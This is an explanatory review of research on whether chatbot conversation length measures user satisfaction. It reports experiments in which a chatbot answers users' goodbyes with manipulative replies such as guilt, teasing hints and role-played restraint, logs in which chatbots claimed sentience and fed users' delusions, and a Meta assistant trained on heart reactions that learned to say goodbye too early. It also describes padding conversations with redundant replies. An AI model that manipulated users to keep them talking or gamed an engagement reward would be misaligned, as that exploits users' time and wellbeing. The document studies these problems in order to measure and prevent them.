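To measure the effect of these replies, De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment in May 2025 with 1,161 people. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 chatbot called Jessie, then sent a goodbye chosen from a short list. Jessie responded with a randomly assigned reply, either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. People could then press a button to end the conversation or stay for up to ten more minutes.

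| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 98 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Physically restrains the user, in role-play | 63 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

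All five replies kept people longer than the friendly farewell did, and the differences were far larger than chance would explain. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." This is a clear example of a redundant reply, since it has no content and gives people a reason to wait for the next one.

This tactic looks more successful when measured by messages than by time or words. People sent almost 16 times as many messages as after a friendly farewell, but stayed only six times as long and wrote seven times as many words. Their messages averaged about five words, roughly half as many as in any other group. A typical message asked to hear what Jessie wanted to say. A developer who tracked only the number of exchanges would see the largest gain in the group that wrote the shortest messages.

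However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of emotional pressure, because the manipulative replies all invited a response and the friendly farewell didn't. A neutral question about the user's plans for the evening might also have kept people in the chat for a while. Adding such a question as a condition would show how much of the effect came from manipulation.

The researchers also told participants to say goodbye after 15 minutes, so the participants didn't decide for themselves when to leave. Some may have stayed to make sure they had finished a paid task. People using an app at home might leave sooner because they have something else to do, or stay longer because they have become attached to the character.

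Replies like these would also barely change a chatbot's average conversation length. In three sets of real conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%. If a companion app had a similar share of farewells, answered 37.4% of them with pressure, and always used the most effective tactic, its users would send only about 0.15 to 0.3 extra messages per conversation on average. A developer could easily miss this change, even though it affects the people who have said they want to go.

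### Curiosity, anger and politeness

De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt just after Jessie's reply, then used mediation analysis to see which feelings could explain the extra time. This method checks whether a reply changed a feeling and whether people with more of that feeling stayed longer. Curiosity helped explain all three measures of engagement after the hint at something more. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after every manipulative reply, but not the extra time, which suggests that people complained in short bursts. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

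A second experiment, with 1,160 people in June 2025, compared the hint with the friendly farewell again and varied the length of the chat beforehand. The hint worked equally well after 5 minutes and after 15. It raised curiosity by about 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale and left enjoyment almost unchanged:

| | Curiosity, friendly farewell | Curiosity, hint | Enjoyment, friendly farewell | Enjoyment, hint |
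|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a 5-minute chat | 50.4 | 68.4 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| After a 15-minute chat | 52.5 | 67.7 | 57.7 | 56.8 |

This is the most direct evidence so far that a chatbot can lengthen a conversation without making it more appealing. However, the enjoyment questions covered only whether people had thought it would be fun or pleasant to continue, not whether they enjoyed the extra minutes. Some people might have enjoyed continuing more than they expected.

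Curiosity also explains less than the researchers' summary implies. In the second experiment it accounted for only six or seven extra seconds and about 0.3 extra messages, whereas the same hint had added 82 seconds and 3.4 messages in the first experiment. A few rating questions can't measure everything people feel, but most of the effect seems to need another explanation.

Politeness may well be one reason people keep talking after a manipulative reply. The researchers read 250 conversations from the first experiment in which people sent at least one more message after such a reply. About 43% of these people answered politely, and 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. One person offered to talk again that evening after Jessie had tried to restrain them. Alexa Prize users were free to leave, but that freedom may matter less when a chatbot talks as if leaving would hurt it.

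XiaoIce's developers thought bad habits would eventually drive users away and so show up in retention. De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the manipulative replies would have this effect by showing 1,137 people a single goodbye and reply from a fictional app and asking whether they would stop using it. On a 100-point scale, their average intention to stop was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 when the chatbot said it needed the user and 74 when it restrained the user, but only 43 when it hinted at something more.

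People recognised the hint as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, but they were no more inclined to stop using the app. The tactic that prolonged conversations the most was therefore also one of the least likely to drive users away. However, participants were reacting to a few lines of text about a fictional app, and someone who met the same tactic every evening might tire of it.

### Very long conversations during delusional spirals

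Users later regretted some of the longest conversations with current chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of 19 people whose chatbot use had caused psychological harm, according to the users or their families. Some came to believe that the chatbot was conscious, others believed that they had discovered new physics or had supernatural powers, and one died by suicide.

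The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was GPT-4o for 81% of messages and GPT-5 for 12%. Most conversations were short even among these users, with a median of 14 messages (about 7 exchanges), so developers who looked only at the median would not have seen anything unusual. A few very long conversations, the longest with 5,067 messages, raised the average to about 82.

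Moore and colleagues developed 28 codes for what a message contained, such as a user expressing romantic interest or a chatbot presenting itself as sentient. They used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted each message, from 0 to 10, given the three messages before it. Scores above a cutoff counted as a match. The researchers checked 560 of these decisions by hand and agreed with 78% of them. Agreement was better for the romantic codes but poor for some others, including the one for chatbots that misrepresent their abilities.

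To find out which messages went with long conversations, the researchers fitted a separate regression for each code:

$$\log R = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 F + \varepsilon$$

$R$ is the number of messages remaining in the conversation, $C$ is 1 if the current message matches the code and 0 if it doesn't, $F$ is the fraction of the conversation already completed, and $\varepsilon$ is the error term. Because the outcome is a logarithm, $e^{\beta_1}$ is a ratio. A value of 2 means that twice as many messages follow when the code is present as when it is absent, at the same relative position in the conversation.

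Conversations continued more than twice as long after romantic messages, whether from the user or the chatbot. They also continued longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, apparently by more than half, and after messages that gave the user's ideas grand significance.

It is tempting to read this as evidence that romance kept people talking, but the regression can't show that, even as a matter of timing. If a conversation has $N$ messages in total, then $R = N(1-F)$, and so

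$$\log R = \log N + \log(1-F)$$

After the model adjusts for $F$, only the total length, $N$, can vary, so the result means little more than that romantic messages were more common in long conversations. For example, one conversation might have 200 messages and no romance, while another has 400 and romance begins at message 201. Halfway through, 100 messages remain in the first and 200 in the second, so romantic messages appear to double the number of messages that follow. But the second conversation had already reached the full length of the first before any romance began.

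Differences between users could produce the same pattern. The chatbots expressed romantic interest in 9% of their messages for the average participant, but in about 23% of all chatbot messages, assuming chatbots wrote half of the total. Romantic messages were therefore concentrated among the people who sent and received the most messages, two of whom supplied almost half of the data. These heavy users may have had long conversations about everything. The researchers adjusted their margins of error to account for each person contributing many messages, but this doesn't remove differences between people.

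A better test would compare the same user's conversations at the same point, such as the fiftieth message, and count how many more messages followed when that message was romantic and when it wasn't. Even then, a user in the mood for a long romantic conversation might have started one regardless of what the chatbot wrote.

In the logs, users and chatbots reinforced each other. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Matching the user's affection could plausibly prolong the conversation, but Moore and colleagues call their findings correlations.

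The sample limits the conclusions further. Participants volunteered, many through a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. Without a comparison group, the study can't show how often romantic or grandiose conversations lead to harm, or whether they are unusually long among people who come to no harm. It does establish that a user can exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot and later regard the experience as damaging, even though the same user might have rated it highly at the time.

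### Four weeks of ChatGPT use

In a larger study of ordinary adults, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have conversations that were personal, non-personal or on any subject. At the end they compared loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive or unhealthy use.

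The randomised part of the study found no significant effects on any of these outcomes. The conversations differed between the groups, but Fang and colleagues found no evidence that an engaging voice or personal topics left people better or worse off. With 981 people split among nine combinations of voice and topic, the study could have missed small effects.

People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This is a correlation, since nobody randomly assigned the amount of use. Heavy use might make people lonelier, lonely people might turn to a chatbot more, or something else, such as losing a job, might lead to both.

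Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, discuss the same trial alongside data from ChatGPT's ordinary users. They report that people who used voice had better emotional well-being when the analysis adjusted for how long they had used the chatbot. This adjustment undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, because the assigned voice could itself have affected how long people talked. The unadjusted comparison between groups, which found no significant effects, is safer.

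The ordinary users showed a similar link between heavy use and dependence. Phang and colleagues ran automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and collected 4,076 survey responses. They compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had ranked in the top 1,000 for voice messages on at least one day. Signs of emotional involvement were more common in the power users' conversations, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of these signs. The two groups gave broadly similar survey answers, although power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend.

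Long conversations can distort this kind of analysis, just as they distorted the counts of praise and complaints for Alana. In the trial, the classifiers checked each message, and a conversation counted as emotional if they flagged any message in it. Phang and colleagues note that this produces more false alarms in long conversations, and they include an analysis that adjusts for it.

Neither paper is strictly about conversation length. The trial's 31,857 conversations averaged roughly ten messages each, so a heavy user could be someone who had many brief chats. The outcomes also differ from satisfaction, since a person can depend on a chatbot and enjoy every conversation with it, and an accurate satisfaction survey would miss the dependence. But the results undermine the idea that people who choose to spend more time with a chatbot must benefit more from it.

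### What companies say about time spent

Companies that make general assistants usually deny that they are trying to maximise use. Moore and colleagues write that chatbot providers often say they "do not optimize for time spent", citing OpenAI's 2025 post *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. They point out that, whatever the companies intended, all 19 participants in their study received the kinds of messages that were associated with longer conversations.

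That doesn't show the statements are false, because a chatbot can pick up habits that prolong conversations without anyone rewarding length. For example, De Freitas and colleagues mention that training on users' preferences can teach a chatbot to flatter people and agree with them. Flattery may keep some people talking, even if the developers never looked at how long conversations lasted.

Chai, by contrast, has openly aimed for longer conversations and more time in its app. Yet in the 2025 audit, its chatbots pressured departing users less often than those of the other four commercial apps. Choosing replies that keep users talking may affect the middle of a conversation more than the end, or Chai may have changed its methods by then. A company's stated objective isn't enough to predict how its chatbot will treat a user who wants to leave.

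A company's denial that it optimizes for time spent can also be true of training but not of how it chooses which version to release. The company might train a model only on people's judgments of its replies and still release whichever version users spend the most time with. Meta, for instance, didn't reward its AI characters directly for continued conversation but still measured use in live tests. To assess a claim about time spent, an outsider would need to know which measures a company uses both in training and in choosing between finished versions.

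## Measures that separate wanted length from redundant length

An exchange count can't show whether users wanted the extra exchanges, but other measures can help. The most direct is having people label each redundant reply, but this is slow. Comparing only conversations of equal length prevents padding from raising a chatbot's score. Software can cheaply estimate satisfaction from chat logs, but outside customer service its estimates agree only weakly with what users report. Developers can make a good measure unreliable by training a chatbot to raise it, as Meta found with heart-shaped reactions.

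### Two invented logs of 12 exchanges

Suppose two people each talk to a different version of a chatbot about baking bread. Both conversations last 12 exchanges, but four of the replies in the second are redundant.

| Exchange | Reply in log A | Reply in log B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what she has been doing | Asks what she has been doing |
| 2 | Asks which flour she uses | Asks which flour she uses |
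| 3 | Explains why her loaf is dense | **Asks again which flour she uses** |
| 4 | Suggests a longer rise | Explains why her loaf is dense |
| 5 | Asks how warm her kitchen is | Suggests a longer rise |
| 6 | Gives a rising time for that temperature | **Suggests a longer rise in other words** |
| 7 | Describes a test for when dough is ready | Asks how warm her kitchen is |
| 8 | Explains how to store the loaf | **Asks again how warm her kitchen is** |
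| 9 | Asks whether she has tried rye | Gives a rising time for that temperature |
| 10 | Explains how rye dough behaves | **Offers a test for when dough is ready, without giving it** |
| 11 | Suggests a first rye recipe | Describes the test |
| 12 | Answers her question about caraway seeds | Explains how to store the loaf |

After the second question about her kitchen, the user in log B writes "I just told you".

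| Measure | Log A | Log B |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 12 | 12 |
| Replies that the user answered | 11 | 11 |
| Exchanges that add new content | 12 | 8 |
| Repeated questions | 0 | 2 |
| User complaints | 0 | 1 |
| Exchanges before the first redundant reply | At least 12 | 2 |

Unlike the first two measures, repeated questions and complaints distinguish between the logs, but repeated questions identify only two of the four redundant replies, and complaints only one. Counting new content identifies all four, but someone has to decide what counts as new.

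Log B takes 12 exchanges to reach the point that log A reaches in eight. If log A's user had left then with everything she wanted, log B would have been 50% longer and looked better to a developer who counted exchanges.

### Labelling each reply

*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) replaces scores with yes-or-no judgments about every reply. Its method, ABC-Eval, has 16 labels, including "Redundant" for a reply that inappropriately repeats earlier information. Other labels mark replies that ignore the user or misremember what the user said.

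To test the method, 46 students held 400 conversations with four chatbots, including Emora, the 2020 Alexa Prize winner. Each conversation had to last at least 30 messages, or about 15 exchanges, so its length did not indicate how much the student enjoyed it. Paid annotators practised on three sample conversations for each group of labels and could continue only if they made few mistakes on the third.

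Annotators agreed more on most of these labels than on ratings from 1 to 5. With 32 conversations per chatbot, the "redundant" label showed significant differences between chatbots in three of the six possible pairs, while an overall quality rating did so in one. The share of redundant replies also helped predict how the students had rated their own conversations, even when the analysis included the other labels.

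The main drawback is the time required. Annotators needed a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation to apply the final set of labels, compared with 2.8 minutes to give a set of ratings for the whole conversation.

The label would also miss some padding. In log B it would cover the repeated advice and probably the repeated questions, but not the offer in exchange 10, which repeats nothing. That reply might even be labeled a "follow-up", meaning one that builds on the previous turn. A developer worried about delayed answers would have to add a label for them.

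### Comparing conversations of the same length

Users' ratings are noisy partly because people use the scale differently. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, studied 3,608 conversations about films with Gunrock, the 2018 Alexa Prize winner, and found that users gave 44% of them the top rating of 5. An expert rated 50 of these top-rated conversations again and gave 27 of them a 4 or less. One user gave a 5 to a conversation in which Gunrock twice asked for a film title again, failed to recognise the Harry Potter series, and kept going until the user said "stop i gotta go".

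Liang and colleagues therefore showed two researchers about 400 pairs of conversations and asked which one would make them more likely to come back. All the conversations had ten turns, so neither side of a pair could win by being longer. The researchers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) They agreed much less with the users:

| Difference between the two users' ratings | Pairs in which the researchers preferred the lower-rated conversation |
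|---|---|
| 1 point | 45% |
| 2 points | 38% |
| 3 points | 22% |
| 4 points | 16% |

When the ratings of two conversations differ by only one point, they are little better than chance at predicting which conversation an expert will prefer.

The study also trained a model to make the comparisons automatically. The model first learned to tell real conversations from copies in which one message had been swapped for a random one. It then replaced each user's rating with the average for the 50 most similar conversations. Finally, the training procedure discarded ratings that made the model worse at predicting the experts' choices on 200 of the pairs. On the other 203 pairs, the finished model matched the experts' choices 89.2% of the time, compared with 73% for a similar model trained on the raw ratings.

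That accuracy is for predicting the experts' judgments, and the last step removed users whose ratings disagreed with them. Some of those users may have enjoyed conversations that the experts disliked. The test was also easier because it left out pairs that the experts couldn't decide between.

A reader comparing logs A and B would probably choose A, but because the method fixes the length, it can't show whether a good conversation of 20 exchanges is better than a good one of ten. It is best suited to checking whether a new version of the chatbot has made conversations worse at a given length.

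### Measuring how long a chatbot lasts

Some chatbots become tiresome after five exchanges, even if they are fine for two. Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Spot The Bot* using survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a treatment. A chatbot "survived" until a human judge recognised it as a bot.

The researchers had chatbots talk to each other and mixed these conversations with ones between people. Judges read only the opening of a conversation, usually the first two, three or five exchanges, and labelled each speaker as human, bot or unsure. If $h_j$ is the chance that judges first recognise a bot at exchange $j$, given that they haven't done so earlier, the chance that it survives beyond exchange $k$ is

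$$S(k) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} (1-h_j)$$

The stopping probability has the same role when the event is the user leaving. However, a redundant reply can lengthen a conversation with a patient user, while it gives a judge another reason to label the speaker a bot.

Each judge saw only one opening, so the exact moment of recognition was unknown. If a judge labelled a speaker a bot after reading five exchanges, the analysis recorded that recognition happened within those five. If not, it recorded that the bot had gone unrecognized for at least five.

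Deriu and colleagues included a deliberately undertrained model that gave mostly general answers. It came last in all three of their tests. They attribute this to repetition that became obvious as the dialogue went on. In one test it won 16% of its decided comparisons, while the best model won 79%. The method usually needed only about 40 conversations for each pair of chatbots to produce a stable ranking, and judging them took roughly 16 minutes.

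However, sounding human is different from satisfying a user. The method ranked a simple baseline above one of the top systems from ConvAI2, a competition in which people had rated their own chats. Five exchanges are also too few to reveal padding that builds up slowly, and people who use a chatbot in 2026 usually know they are talking to one.

A developer could keep the survival analysis but change the event to the first redundant reply. Survival would then be two exchanges for log B and at least 12 for log A. If a user left before any redundant reply, the analysis would record survival up to that point. This works only if leaving is unrelated to how soon a redundant reply would have come. If users leave because they can tell that redundant replies are coming, the analysis will overestimate the chatbot's survival.

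### Predicting satisfaction during the conversation

A user's rating comes too late to improve the conversation being rated. In *User Satisfaction Prediction in Open-Domain Conversational Systems*, Ingyu Choi (2020) tried to predict satisfaction after every turn, so that a chatbot could adjust during the conversation. The model, ConvSAT, used conversations with Irisbot, Emory University's 2018 Alexa Prize entry. It combined the words both sides had used so far with 51 other signals, such as changes of topic and how long users took to respond.

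ConvSAT agreed with human annotators at 79.3% of turns on whether the user was satisfied, compared with about 57% for always guessing the more common answer. At the end of a conversation, it correctly predicted whether the user's own rating was above 3.5 in 73.1% of only 93 conversations, compared with about 59% for the same kind of guessing.

Length influenced the labels in both the training data and the main test. Labelling about 81,000 training turns by hand was impractical, so Choi used rules, one of which counted four or more turns on the same topic as a sign of satisfaction. The annotators who labelled the test turns were also told to consider how long the conversation had stayed on a topic. Yet in the same data, conversation length correlated with users' ratings at only 0.095. A chatbot could raise its predicted satisfaction by spreading one answer over four turns, and log B, which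 is entirely about bread, would score well under that rule.

Long pauses before the user spoke were one of the most informative signals. They tended to go with dissatisfaction, perhaps because the user hadn't understood the reply or didn't know how to answer it. Tone of voice also helps a little. Kim and colleagues predicted ratings from the sentiment in users' speech and words with a correlation of 0.24, about as well as human listeners did.

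### Estimating satisfaction from the logs of language-model chats

Text chats have no tone of voice, so recent studies rely mostly on users' follow-up messages. *WildFeedback* (2024) used GPT-4 to find signs of dissatisfaction in these messages, and about half of these signs were requests for a revision. Each request adds an exchange, so a developer who measures engagement by counting exchanges would count the most common sign of dissatisfaction as engagement.

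Many dissatisfied users give no such clear sign. *Beyond Fluent Responses* tested several methods of ranking 824 messages to ChatGPT by how likely they were to come from a dissatisfied user. Users had marked the preceding reply as dissatisfying for 17.8% of the messages, so a random ranking would have an average precision of about 17.8%. The best method reached 33%. GPT-5.1 reached only 26% when given the user's message alone, and 20% when also given the preceding reply, partly because it could misclassify an ordinary change of subject as annoyance.

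Knowing the user helps. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, had scores from 90 people for 6,474 replies in Chinese conversations about planning meals, gifts, trips and courses of study. They compared several ways of predicting these scores:

| Method | Correlation with the user's own scores |
|---|---|
| Language models that judged the reply without the user's history | 0.13 to 0.21 |
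| Reusing a score from the same user's history | 0.33 |
| Language model with a summary of the user's past scores and preferences | 0.36 |

The summary produced the best predictions, but reusing an old score did almost as well. Much of the gain may therefore come from knowing whether a user rates generously, which wouldn't help a developer decide whether a particular reply was redundant.

Estimates of satisfaction are much better in customer service. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026), GPT-4.1 predicted customers' ratings from transcripts with a correlation of about 0.65. Satisfaction is probably easier to estimate there because a customer has a problem that the company either solves or doesn't. Only 537 of the 8,880 conversations had a rating, though, so nobody knows how accurate the predictions were for the other 94%.

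Matching users' own judgments is a demanding test, and some studies rely on outside readers instead. *WildFeedback* compared GPT-4's labels with those of four expert annotators. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a DeepSeek model scored satisfaction in programming chats, and researchers then reviewed the scores. These checks can catch obvious mistakes, but outside readers may miss the same things the model does.

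### Simulated users with stated needs

Whether an exchange is redundant can depend on the user. A detailed comparison of hotels may be redundant for a traveller who wants a single recommendation but useful to another. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around such differences, with 806 tasks in areas such as health, travel and coding. A language model plays the user, following a card that describes the user's needs and habits. The assistant being tested never sees the card and has to learn the user's needs from the conversation.

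In most areas, different simulated users start from the same question and the same first reply, so later differences come from how the conversation develops. The users can stop when they have had enough. The benchmark has separate scores for how well the assistant did the task and how well it met the user's needs. It counts a need only after the user has expressed it and the assistant has had a chance to respond. A third score is for whether the simulated user followed its card.

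Deng and colleagues tested 20 current models and found that those that did the task well did not always meet the user's needs. The two goals can conflict in the travel tasks, where the original scoring required a recorded choice but some users wanted to compare more options or put off deciding. A measure that rewarded the fastest choice would penalise an assistant for giving these users the extra exchanges they wanted.

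A developer could use the same setup to count the exchanges between a user stating a need and the assistant meeting it. In log B, for example, the user would wait one exchange longer than necessary for the dough test. But a simulated user's patience comes from its instructions and may not resemble a real person's. The tasks also have goals, whereas someone who just wants to chat may not have a need that could be written on a card.

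### When Meta trained on heart reactions

Explicit reactions such as hearts avoid some of this guesswork. A heart, like Chai's label for replies that users did not regenerate, applies to a single reply, so a chatbot can't raise its rate of hearts just by adding exchanges. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies from Meta's assistant would receive hearts. Across ten versions of the assistant not trained for hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests.

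They then trained two new versions of the assistant with different weights on the predicted hearts:

| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts, live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and the assistant learned to say goodbye too soon. When one user greeted it, it answered that it had been nice chatting. Both new versions also ended their replies with about half as many follow-up questions.

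The reward model still predicted hearts, but hearts had become a weaker indicator of reply quality. The same could happen to conversation length, even though it correlated strongly with ratings among the socialbots of 2017.

Because hearts rewarded early goodbyes and conversation length can reward delayed ones, recording both would make either problem easier to notice.

### A test for any length metric

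A developer can test length as a measure of satisfaction by randomly assigning users to two versions of the chatbot and keeping each person on the same version for about a month. For both groups, the developer records conversation length, user ratings, the share of replies that are redundant, and the share of users who return. The developer then checks whether the version with longer conversations also does better on the other measures.

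The comparison has to include everyone assigned to each version. In the Athena trials, conversations that contained a personal question looked much better than average, but the two randomised groups were almost the same. The developer should also ask both groups for ratings in the same way and check that similar shares respond. Annotators who label a random sample of conversations for redundancy shouldn't know which version produced each one.

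The test must be large enough for the least sensitive measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

observations, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the measure. The table assumes one conversation per user for length and ratings. It uses Athena's rating variance of 1.85 and its 20% response rate, and the other starting values are illustrative.

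| Measure | Starting value | Difference to detect | Users needed per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation length | 20 exchanges, with a standard deviation of 20 | 2 exchanges | 1,600 |
| Rating | 20% of users respond | 0.1 points | 14,500 |
| Return after 30 days | 20% of users | 1 percentage point | 25,600 |

With 5,000 users per version, the developer would almost certainly detect the gain in length but would probably miss a fall of 0.1 points in ratings. A finding of longer conversations with no significant change in ratings may therefore mean only that the test was too small to detect the fall. Reporting the range of rating changes consistent with the data would make this clear.

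With a large enough test, the combination of results is informative:

| Length | Redundant replies | Ratings and return visits | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Same or down | Up | Users wanted the extra exchanges |
| Up | Up | Same or down | The chatbot is padding its conversations |
| Up | Same | Same | Something else changed, such as response speed |
| Down | Down | Up | The chatbot now wastes less of the user's time |

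Ratings and return visits may move in opposite directions. Conversation length doesn't show which of the two to trust, so the developer would have to ask some returning users why they came back.

If the developer trains the chatbot to increase length after a passing result, they should repeat the test with the newly trained version. The training may introduce ways of adding exchanges that neither earlier version used.
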